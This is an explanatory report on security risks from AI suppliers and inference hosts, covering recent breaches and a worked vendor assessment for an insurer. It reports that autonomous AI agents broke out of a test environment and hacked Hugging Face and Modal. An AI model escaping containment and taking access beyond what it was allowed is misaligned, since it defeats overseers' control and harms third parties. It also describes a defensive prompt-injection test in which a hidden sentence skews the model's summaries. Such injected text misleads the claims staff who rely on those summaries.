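Suppose an insurer asks a host for a summary of one letter. Under zero data retention, the host returns the summary and keeps neither it nor the letter. The insurer then uploads 10,000 old letters for the host to sort overnight. The host has to store them until the job has run, and often stores the results until the insurer collects them. The insurer also gives the host a key to fetch new letters each week. An intruder who breaks in the next day won't find the first letter or its summary, but can copy the 10,000 letters and use the key.

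Notion's transcripts came from sorting jobs of this kind, so they were probably in a stored file. Fireworks' response also suggests that stored files were the weak point. The company temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets for batch jobs and training, but kept offering a training tool that doesn't retain data.

The promise did not cover Cursor's traces because they were in Cursor's own storage, where no retention agreement with Fireworks could have removed them. Cursor's privacy mode did protect the people who used it, because their prompts and code were never in the traces.

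A customer should therefore ask the supplier for two lists. The first should include every file, log and model that the supplier stores for the customer, with a deletion date for each. The second should include all of the customer's own data stores that the supplier can access. Uber and Cursor would have needed the second list to find their exposure.

### Five other incidents

In November 2025, a thief used a fraudulent text message to get into Mixpanel, a company that measures how people use websites and apps. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) explains that OpenAI was using Mixpanel to study how developers used its API. OpenAI lists the exposed details as names, email addresses, rough locations, browser details, referring websites and account identifiers. The list includes no prompts or API keys, but the exposed details would still help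 a thief write a convincing fake email from OpenAI to the people who manage a company's API account.

Vercel, which hosts web applications, disclosed a breach on 19 April 2026. The intruder got in through an outside AI tool that an employee used, took over the employee's work account, and read environment variables that customers hadn't marked as sensitive. The breach also affected services built on Vercel. AI Stats' *Security Notice* (2026) reports that AI Stats replaced its internal credentials but couldn't replace keys that its customers managed. It asked those customers to replace the keys as a precaution, although it had found no evidence of access to their data.

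In May 2026, Braintrust, which makes software for testing and monitoring AI applications, told customers to replace their keys after somebody got into one of its Amazon cloud accounts. Customers store keys to their model providers with Braintrust so that it can run tests for them. A thief who gets one of these keys can run up charges or use whatever else the key gives access to, even if the customer has never put a confidential document into Braintrust.

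In a case found in April 2026, data-labelling contractors obtained an Anthropic API key. They took no customer data, but that one key gave access to several models.

Fortune (2026) reports that autonomous OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models. When it published the notice, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data.

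The same agents also breached Modal, another company that runs AI work for customers. Modal's chief technology officer told Fortune that the agents had exploited a gap in a customer's code, and that Modal's own systems had no flaw. If so, a security review of Modal would not have revealed the gap, and the customer would have had to review its own code to find it.

| Incident | Way in | Access or credential obtained | Data reached | Time to notice | Control that would have limited the loss |
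|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel and OpenAI (November 2025) | Fraudulent text message | Some of Mixpanel's internal systems | Names, email addresses and account identifiers | Delay unclear; Mixpanel noticed on 8 November and OpenAI announced it on 26 November | Sending random identifiers instead of names and email addresses |
| Vercel (April 2026) | Outside AI tool | An employee's work account | Customers' settings, which could include keys | Unclear | Narrow permissions for outside tools; treating every stored key as sensitive |
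| Braintrust (May 2026) | Unclear | An Amazon cloud account | Customers' keys to model providers | Unclear | Separate keys with spending limits and expiry dates |
| Anthropic's contractors (found April 2026) | Flaw in a data collection platform | An API key | Several models, but no weights or customer data | About two weeks | A key limited to the models and network the work required |
| Hugging Face (July 2026) | OpenAI agents under test | Several service credentials | Some internal datasets | Probably within a week | Short-lived credentials that each open one service |

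### Keys that are less useful to a thief

A permanent key is much more useful to a thief than a token that lasts an hour, opens only one job's files and works only from the supplier's production machines.

If Uber's storage had served licence images in batches of 500, with a separate token for each batch, a thief with one token could have taken 500 people's records instead of 149,346. This assumes that the supplier could have worked in batches, but Uber hasn't described the job the supplier was doing.

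Each restriction helps against a different kind of theft. An expiry time helps if the thief finds the token in an old log, and a network restriction helps if the thief tries to use it from another computer. Neither stops an intruder who is already on the machine running the job, but limiting which files the token opens still limits what that intruder can take with it. The customer should also make sure that the permitted network excludes the supplier's development machines, because an intruder at Fireworks ran a program on machines of that kind.

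Short-lived tokens are still vulnerable because an intruder may be able to request them the same way the supplier does. The customer's system should therefore limit how many tokens it issues in a day and refuse requests for batches that the supplier has already processed.

Keys to AI models also need a spending limit. Greig reports that investigators at Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, saw LLMjacking produce charges of more than $100,000 in a day and a total of $1 million at some organisations. If a testing tool normally spends $40 a day, the customer can cap its key at $100. The customer would also notice if someone stole the key and used it heavily, because the tool would stop working when charges reached the cap.

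### Secrets in logs and data nobody needed to send

Coding agents collect secrets by accident. When an agent opens a configuration file to find out why a program won't start, any password in the file becomes part of the trace. The supplier may then store the trace, copy it to a training bucket and give a host the key to that bucket, as Cursor did.

Scanning software can remove many secrets before the supplier stores a trace. It works well on keys with a recognisable format, such as a fixed opening followed by forty random characters, but may miss a database password like "harbour-lights-7". Cursor has since extended its scanning to all its code repositories and some other internal data. The customer can help by keeping passwords out of the files an agent may open.

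Deletion dates limit the damage from the scanner's mistakes. By October 2026, every trace from 2025 was at least nine months old, so a six-month limit would have emptied most of the bucket, but Cursor would also have lost training data. A compromise is to keep the useful traces and cancel every credential that a new scan finds in them.

The customer can also send the supplier less data. Notion lost both invented test data and real transcripts at Fireworks. The loss of the test data did not harm its customers, but the loss of the transcripts meant Notion had to warn the affected customers on 9 November, and it was still investigating on 12 November. When a job only tests whether a system works, invented records are often good enough.

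### Noticing a valid key in the wrong hands

An alert that responds only to failed logins will miss someone using a stolen key that still works, so the customer has to look for changes in how the key is used. Suppose a supplier's program reads about 2,000 files each night from two known addresses. The customer could set alerts for reads from any other address, reads of more than 4,000 files in a night, or requests to list every folder.

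If the alert goes off whenever the supplier adds a server, staff will start to ignore it. A patient thief could also stay below the limit of 4,000 files a night and take 100,000 in under a month, so it is still necessary to limit which files the key opens.

A decoy can help detect a patient thief. The customer either puts a file with a tempting name in the storage area and makes sure no legitimate job opens it, or plants a fake credential in a log. Opening the file or trying the credential sets off an alert. Decoys cost little, and the customer can test the file by opening it from an unfamiliar computer and timing how long the security team takes to call.

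The supplier should run similar checks on its own staff credentials. If a reviewer asks about these checks, a good answer would describe the most recent alert, its cause and how quickly someone cancelled the credential.

### Practising the cut-off

Notion disconnected Fireworks overnight after a warning that concerned only test data. This was the right decision, because Fireworks' first account understated the damage, both for Notion and for Fireworks' customers overall. A customer should assume that a breach is at least as bad as the supplier first says, and should disconnect the supplier before the investigation ends.

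To do this quickly, the customer needs a list of three groups of credentials: the keys it gave the supplier, the supplier's keys that the customer's own programs use, and any keys to other companies' services that the customer stored with the supplier. The last group is easy to forget. It included the secrets in Fireworks' evaluation jobs, which closing a Fireworks account would not have disabled.

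In a simple rehearsal, the customer cancels the supplier's access on a quiet morning, notes what stops working and times how long it takes to restore service with new keys or another host. Cursor switched off more of its services than the evidence required, which disrupted some features for its users. A company that has practised knows which services depend on the supplier and may be able to leave the others running.

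Before deleting its data at the supplier, the customer should save an inventory of what was there and ask the supplier to preserve its access logs. Notion could not identify the transcripts until Fireworks sent it the affected dataset. With an inventory, a customer would at least know the worst case on the first day.

### What public incidents leave out

Most of these incidents involved stolen credentials, and none of the companies reported that someone had extracted customer data by prompting a model. This doesn't prove that extraction is rare, because it may go unnoticed. Using a stolen key leaves entries in access logs and may produce a large bill, and publishing a tampered extension is likely to attract attention. Someone who extracts an account number from a fine-tuned model sends prompts that look ordinary and leaves the original file in place.

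American states generally require companies to notify people when a thief gets their names and driver's licence numbers, which is why outsiders know how many people Uber's breach affected. But companies can't report extractions they never notice, so these laws reveal only some losses.

Suppose criminals carried out 100 credential thefts and 100 extractions in a year. If companies noticed and reported 60% of the thefts but only 1% of the extractions, the public record would contain 60 thefts and one extraction. A reader would conclude that theft was sixty times as common, although the two were equally common.

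No one knows how often attackers extract customer data from trained models, and it could be rare. An attacker needs access to the right model and some idea of what to ask it, while a stolen key can be sold the same day. It makes sense for customers to deal with credentials first, because criminals are known to steal them. But the lack of reported extractions isn't a good reason to let a supplier train models on customer data.

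The role of AI suppliers is also hard to see in public records. Uber didn't name Fireworks in the notice it filed, and the connection became public because TechCrunch reporters identified the company. Without their reporting, the case would have looked like a breach at an ordinary service provider. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers and has said that others besides Notion and Cursor are dealing with the incident, so the three public accounts may not be typical.

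Under zero data retention, a supplier stores no prompts, so an intruder has less to steal, but the supplier can't later reread them to find out whether somebody was extracting data. It can still record the number, length and timing of each account's requests. A reviewer can ask what the supplier would notice if one account sent 3,000 short, nearly identical requests to the customer's fine-tuned model over a weekend, and who would be on duty to look into it.

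## A worked assessment of one supplier

Suppose an American insurer handles 40,000 injury claims a year. Its claims staff spend much of their time reading medical notes, so it wants an AI system to summarise each file and list missing documents. The supplier would fine-tune an open-weight model on 6,000 of the insurer's old claims, run it on an inference host's machines and use a separate monitoring service to find faults. The case is invented, including every test result and cost, but the insurer follows real guides, although these address hospitals, banks and technology buyers in general.

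The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises starting the assessment before any supplier is involved, so the insurer first writes down the problem, who will check the output, and whether something simpler than AI would be enough. A better search tool wouldn't be enough, because staff would still have to read the notes. The insurer also rules out using the model to approve or reject claims.

### Drawing the data flow

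The insurer asks one of the supplier's engineers, not a salesperson, to trace a single claim through the system:

1. The supplier's program uses a key to fetch the file from the insurer's document store.
2. It saves the text in its own database and sends a copy to the inference host.
3. The host runs the model and returns a summary.
4. The supplier saves the summary and sends it to the insurer's staff.
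5. The monitoring service receives timings and error reports from the supplier's program.

The host would also hold the 6,000 training files and the fine-tuned weights.

The exercise reveals two problems that a list of subprocessors would not have shown. The key gives access to the insurer's whole document store, including personnel files, and the engineer isn't sure what the error reports contain.

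### Ranking the supplier

NIST (2024) suggests ranking suppliers by their importance to the business, the sensitivity of the data they handle and their access to the customer's systems. Higher-ranked suppliers then have to meet stricter requirements.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's scoring method for AI gives a system 0 to 3 points each for harm to patients from a wrong answer, influence on clinical decisions, autonomy, data sensitivity and the risk of bias. With the method adapted to insurance claims, the supplier's system scores 3 for data sensitivity, 2 for influence on decisions and 1 for each of the others. Its total of 8 is at the top of the Council's medium band.

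That seems fair for the harm a bad summary could do, but the total is a poor measure of the harm from a theft. A tool that only stored medical notes might score 3 for data and 0 for everything else. The Council's scale would class that as low risk, although a thief who broke into the tool would get the same notes.

The insurer therefore ranks security separately, using the highest score on any of NIST's three criteria instead of the total. The medical notes alone put this supplier in the top group, so it gets a full review.

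### How many files the supplier holds

The supplier proposes to keep claims for seven years. The insurer can work out how many files a thief would find at any one time:

files held = files received per year × days kept / 365

The supplier will hold about 3,300 files if it deletes each one after 30 days, but eventually 280,000, or 85 times as many, if it keeps them for seven years. The insurer keeps the original claims and doesn't need a second archive, so it asks the supplier to delete each file after 30 days.

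Backups have to count towards the 30 days. If the supplier deleted its working copy on day 30 but kept backups for another 35 days, it would hold about 7,100 files. The training files are separate, and 6,000 of them would outnumber the current claims.

Short retention doesn't protect files that arrive while an intruder has access. An intruder who went unnoticed for 60 days could copy every incoming claim, about 6,600 more, even if the supplier deleted each one the same day.

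### Choosing the evidence

The insurer sets ten controls that the supplier must meet before it receives a real claim. The insurer decides in advance what would count as failing each one, because a bad result is easier to excuse once the claims department is impatient to start.

NIST's examples of evidence range from a supplier's own statement to certificates and inspections. The insurer prefers to run its own tests where it can, since the results depend less on what the supplier says. It can't test how quickly the supplier would report a future breach, so the best evidence available is a contract clause. The insurer takes its questions from the AI Controls Matrix and the Health Sector Coordinating Council's list of 69 questions, leaving out any whose answer wouldn't affect the decision.

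The insurer also adapts a sample clause from the Council that makes the customer the owner of any custom model trained on its data. This gives the insurer a copy of the fine-tuned weights, which it can use to check the host's answers or move the model elsewhere.

### A pilot with planted records

The pilot uses 2,000 invented claims, so a failure exposes nobody. Some are marker records, which contain unique details such as a made-up surname or an email address used only in that record. If those details turn up somewhere else, the insurer knows which record they came from. Open Security Architecture's *SI-20 Tainting* reproduces a NIST control in which an organisation likewise plants data to find out whether anyone has improperly removed information. Adding false email names is one of the simplest ways to do this.

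The insurer puts 20 markers in claims with damaged scans, which are meant to make the supplier's program fail. The supplier's engineer then searches the monitoring service while the insurer watches and finds 14 of the 20 markers, although the supplier had said on its questionnaire that the service received no claim text. The supplier had turned off ordinary logging of claim text but had forgotten that error reports included whatever the program was working on. The supplier removes the text from the reports, and a second test finds no markers.

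On day 31, the supplier and the host search for the other markers. The working copies are gone, but the supplier's backups still contain the markers. The supplier agrees to delete working copies after 23 days and backups seven days later.

The insurer also tests whether a trial model has memorised account numbers planted in the invented claims used to train it. Ten of the numbers appear once in the claims, and another ten appear ten times each. After 3,000 prompts for each number, the model has produced none of the first group and two of the second. The supplier removes repeated passages and retrains the model, and neither number appears again. The insurer will have to repeat the test on the final model, because real claims are messier than invented ones.

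Claimants write some of the text in these files and have money at stake, so the insurer also tests for prompt injection. It hides a sentence in a claimant's letter telling the model to write that the notes mention no earlier back injury. The attack works in 3 of 50 attempts. The model has no tools and can't contact outside addresses, so a hidden sentence can't make it send the file to anyone but can still make its summary misleading. The Council recommends treating AI output as untrusted until someone has validated it. The insurer therefore requires staff to check the original notes before they decide any claim over $10,000.

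Markers can also help the insurer detect thefts after the pilot, but they won't reveal every one. If the insurer keeps 20 markers among the 3,300 files at the supplier, a thief who took every file and emailed 100 of the claimants at random would have about a 46% chance of reaching at least one marker address. The insurer has to add new markers every month as the old ones reach their deletion date, and label them in its own system so that nobody pays an invented claim.

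### The results

| Control | Strongest evidence available | What counts as failure | Result | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's key opens only claims awaiting a summary | Insurer tries the key on other folders | Another folder opens | Failed; passed with a new key | A thief could still fetch waiting claims |
| The host separates customers | Contract for dedicated machines; penetration test summary | Shared machines or an unrepaired serious flaw | Passed | Flaws in the host's management software |
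| All copies go within 30 days | Search for markers on day 31 | Any marker found | Failed; passed after backups changed | Copies in places nobody searched |
| The monitoring service gets no claim text | Markers in claims that cause errors | Any marker found | Failed; passed after a fix | An update could undo the fix |
| Nobody trains shared models on the claims | Contract with audit rights | Any exception, including for feedback | Passed | A broken promise would be hard to detect |
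| The tuned model doesn't reveal training records | Planted account numbers | Any number appears | Failed; passed after retraining | A different prompt might work |
| The host runs the agreed model | Substitution test against the insurer's copy | Two failed tests in a row | Passed | Compression may go unnoticed |
| A claim can't make the system send data out | Injection tests; check of network settings | Any request to an outside address | Passed | Misleading summaries |
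| The host's staff can't read claims during processing | Hardware attestation | No valid report | Not proved | Staff or an intruder could read claims |
| Every company reports suspected theft within 24 hours | Contracts along the whole chain | A longer deadline | Passed | A company may not notice the theft |

Four of the ten controls failed at first, and the supplier fixed all four. An insurer that had relied on the questionnaire would have sent real medical notes to the monitoring service.

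### When the supplier can't prove a control

The host says its staff can't read customers' prompts. But it has no confidential computing machines that could provide attestation, and its SOC 2 report doesn't cover the tool its engineers use to repair live servers. The supplier can't prove the claim either, because it doesn't run those servers.

*Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators issued in 2023, says that a bank that can't get the information it wants should record what it couldn't find out and understand the resulting risk. The bank then has the same four choices as the insurer: look for other information, add its own controls, add monitoring, or consider another company.

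The insurer can send the supplier less data. It can replace names, addresses and policy numbers with codes, without sharing the list that matches codes to people. It can also hold back the most sensitive claims, such as those that mention HIV or psychiatric treatment. A leak would then do less harm, although some notes would still identify people.

**The insurer could run the model itself** because it has the weights. At two minutes per claim, one machine could process the 160 claims that arrive each working day in under five and a half hours. If a suitable machine costs $4 an hour and runs for eight hours on 250 days a year, the annual bill is $8,000. Staff would cost much more. Half the time of an engineer who costs $160,000 a year comes to $80,000, and somebody would have to cover that engineer's holidays.

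The customer could accept the risk. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that a customer has a formal process for doing this when it postpones a fix. Here, a named executive would sign a statement of what the host can't prove, how many claims this affects and when the acceptance expires. The expiry date helps prevent a temporary exception from becoming permanent.

If the insurer refused, it would lose the time savings but send no claims to the host. It would still need to watch what its staff do, since people who liked the pilot might start pasting medical notes into an ordinary chatbot.

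### The decision and its conditions

The insurer combines the first three choices. It approves the system for six months at one office, which handles 4,000 claims a year. It sends only coded files and leaves out the most sensitive cases. The supplier then holds at most about 330 files at a time. The chief risk officer signs the acceptance. By the end of the six months, the host must provide attested machines or the supplier must install the system in the insurer's own cloud account. Otherwise the insurer stops using the system.

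The 6,000 training files would have been a larger exposure than the current claims. But training is a one-off job, so the insurer rents a machine in its own cloud account, where the supplier's engineers do the work. The host receives only the finished weights, after they have passed the memorisation test.

Several of the contract's terms come from the Health Sector Coordinating Council's samples. The supplier must give 30 days' notice of planned updates, and the insurer may delay or reject them. When the contract ends, the supplier must destroy any model trained on the medical notes. If the supplier claims that a model no longer contains patient data, an expert must confirm the claim.

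The Council warns that updates can reset security settings to their defaults, so the insurer repeats the damaged-scan test after every update. Larger changes require more work:

| Trigger for a new review | What the insurer does |
|---|---|
| A new base model or further fine-tuning | Repeats the memorisation, injection and accuracy tests, and gets a new reference copy |
| A new subprocessor | Redraws the data flow, checks the contract terms and searches for markers |
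| A new connector, for example to staff email | Ranks the supplier again and repeats the key and injection tests |
| An incident at any company in the chain | Cancels keys at once, then investigates |
| A new use, such as recommending which claims to reject | Starts again from the written justification |
| A year with none of these | Reads new audit reports and updates the lists of keys and stored copies |

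After a serious incident, the Council's sample terms require the supplier to explain the cause and show that it has fixed the flaws before the customer reconnects. If intruders may have reached the supplier's underlying systems, an independent penetration test must also find no continuing threat.

### A lighter review for low-risk tools

The full review takes the insurer's staff 140 hours: 10 for the data flow and ranking, 30 for documents, 35 for the contract, 50 for the pilot and 15 for the decision. A tool that books meeting rooms doesn't justify that much work, so the insurer skips the pilot and spends six hours checking what data the tool receives, how staff log in, whether the supplier trains on the data, when it deletes the data and whom to call after a breach.

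*72% of Banks Don't Know Which Vendors Use AI* (2026) puts most supplier-risk teams at one or two people for more than 300 suppliers. This is a rough trade figure, but it shows why a company can't fully review every supplier. Two people who each work 1,600 hours a year would need about 13 years to give 300 suppliers the full review. Giving 10 suppliers the full review and the other 290 the lighter one would take 3,140 of their 3,200 hours a year. Even this plan is too ambitious, because it leaves almost no time for incidents or repeat reviews.

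A lighter review is risky if the tool later gains new AI features, such as an assistant that reads staff email, because customers often don't know about such changes. In a survey by Ncontracts, which sells supplier-management software, 72% of financial institutions were only partially aware of which suppliers used AI (*72% of Banks Don't Know Which Vendors Use AI*). Asking every supplier a short question each year about new AI features and connectors would catch some of these changes.

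### Customers with little bargaining power

A small customer usually can't get a large supplier to agree to all this in a contract. A clinic with twelve employees won't persuade a leading model developer to rewrite its terms or admit an inspector. Even the insurer in this example has influence only over its supplier. Its 40,000 claims a year are a large order for the supplier but may be too few to matter to the host.

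But several of the most useful controls don't require the supplier's agreement. The clinic can remove names before it sends a document, give the supplier a key to only one folder, plant markers and turn off connectors it doesn't need. Fireworks' customers could have reduced their losses by handing over keys with narrower access. A small customer can also choose a supplier whose standard terms include short retention, which is easier than negotiating for it.

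Customers can also share the work. The Federal Reserve notes that banks may gain an advantage by negotiating as a group and can use joint reviews, as long as they comply with competition law. Each bank still has to consider whether the results fit its own use, because a review of a supplier's chatbot won't cover the fine-tuning service that another bank wants. The Federal Reserve's *Third-Party Risk Management*, a guide for community banks, says a small bank can hire outsiders to do parts of the review but remains responsible for managing the risk.

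Regulators may eventually get information that individual customers can't. In December 2025, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state insurance regulators in the US, published a draft, *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025). It would give regulators access to suppliers' data and models in areas including claims. However, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), a July draft of the first phase, covers only pricing and underwriting for property and casualty insurance, so it would not apply to the claims system in this example.

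PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that the July proposal could require suppliers to document a model's purpose, inputs, limitations and performance. That would help an insurer judge whether a model works, but it wouldn't show who can read a claim on the host's servers. If a small insurer can't find that out, and can't remove enough sensitive detail from the files that a leak would do little harm, it should keep them on its own machines or do without the system.
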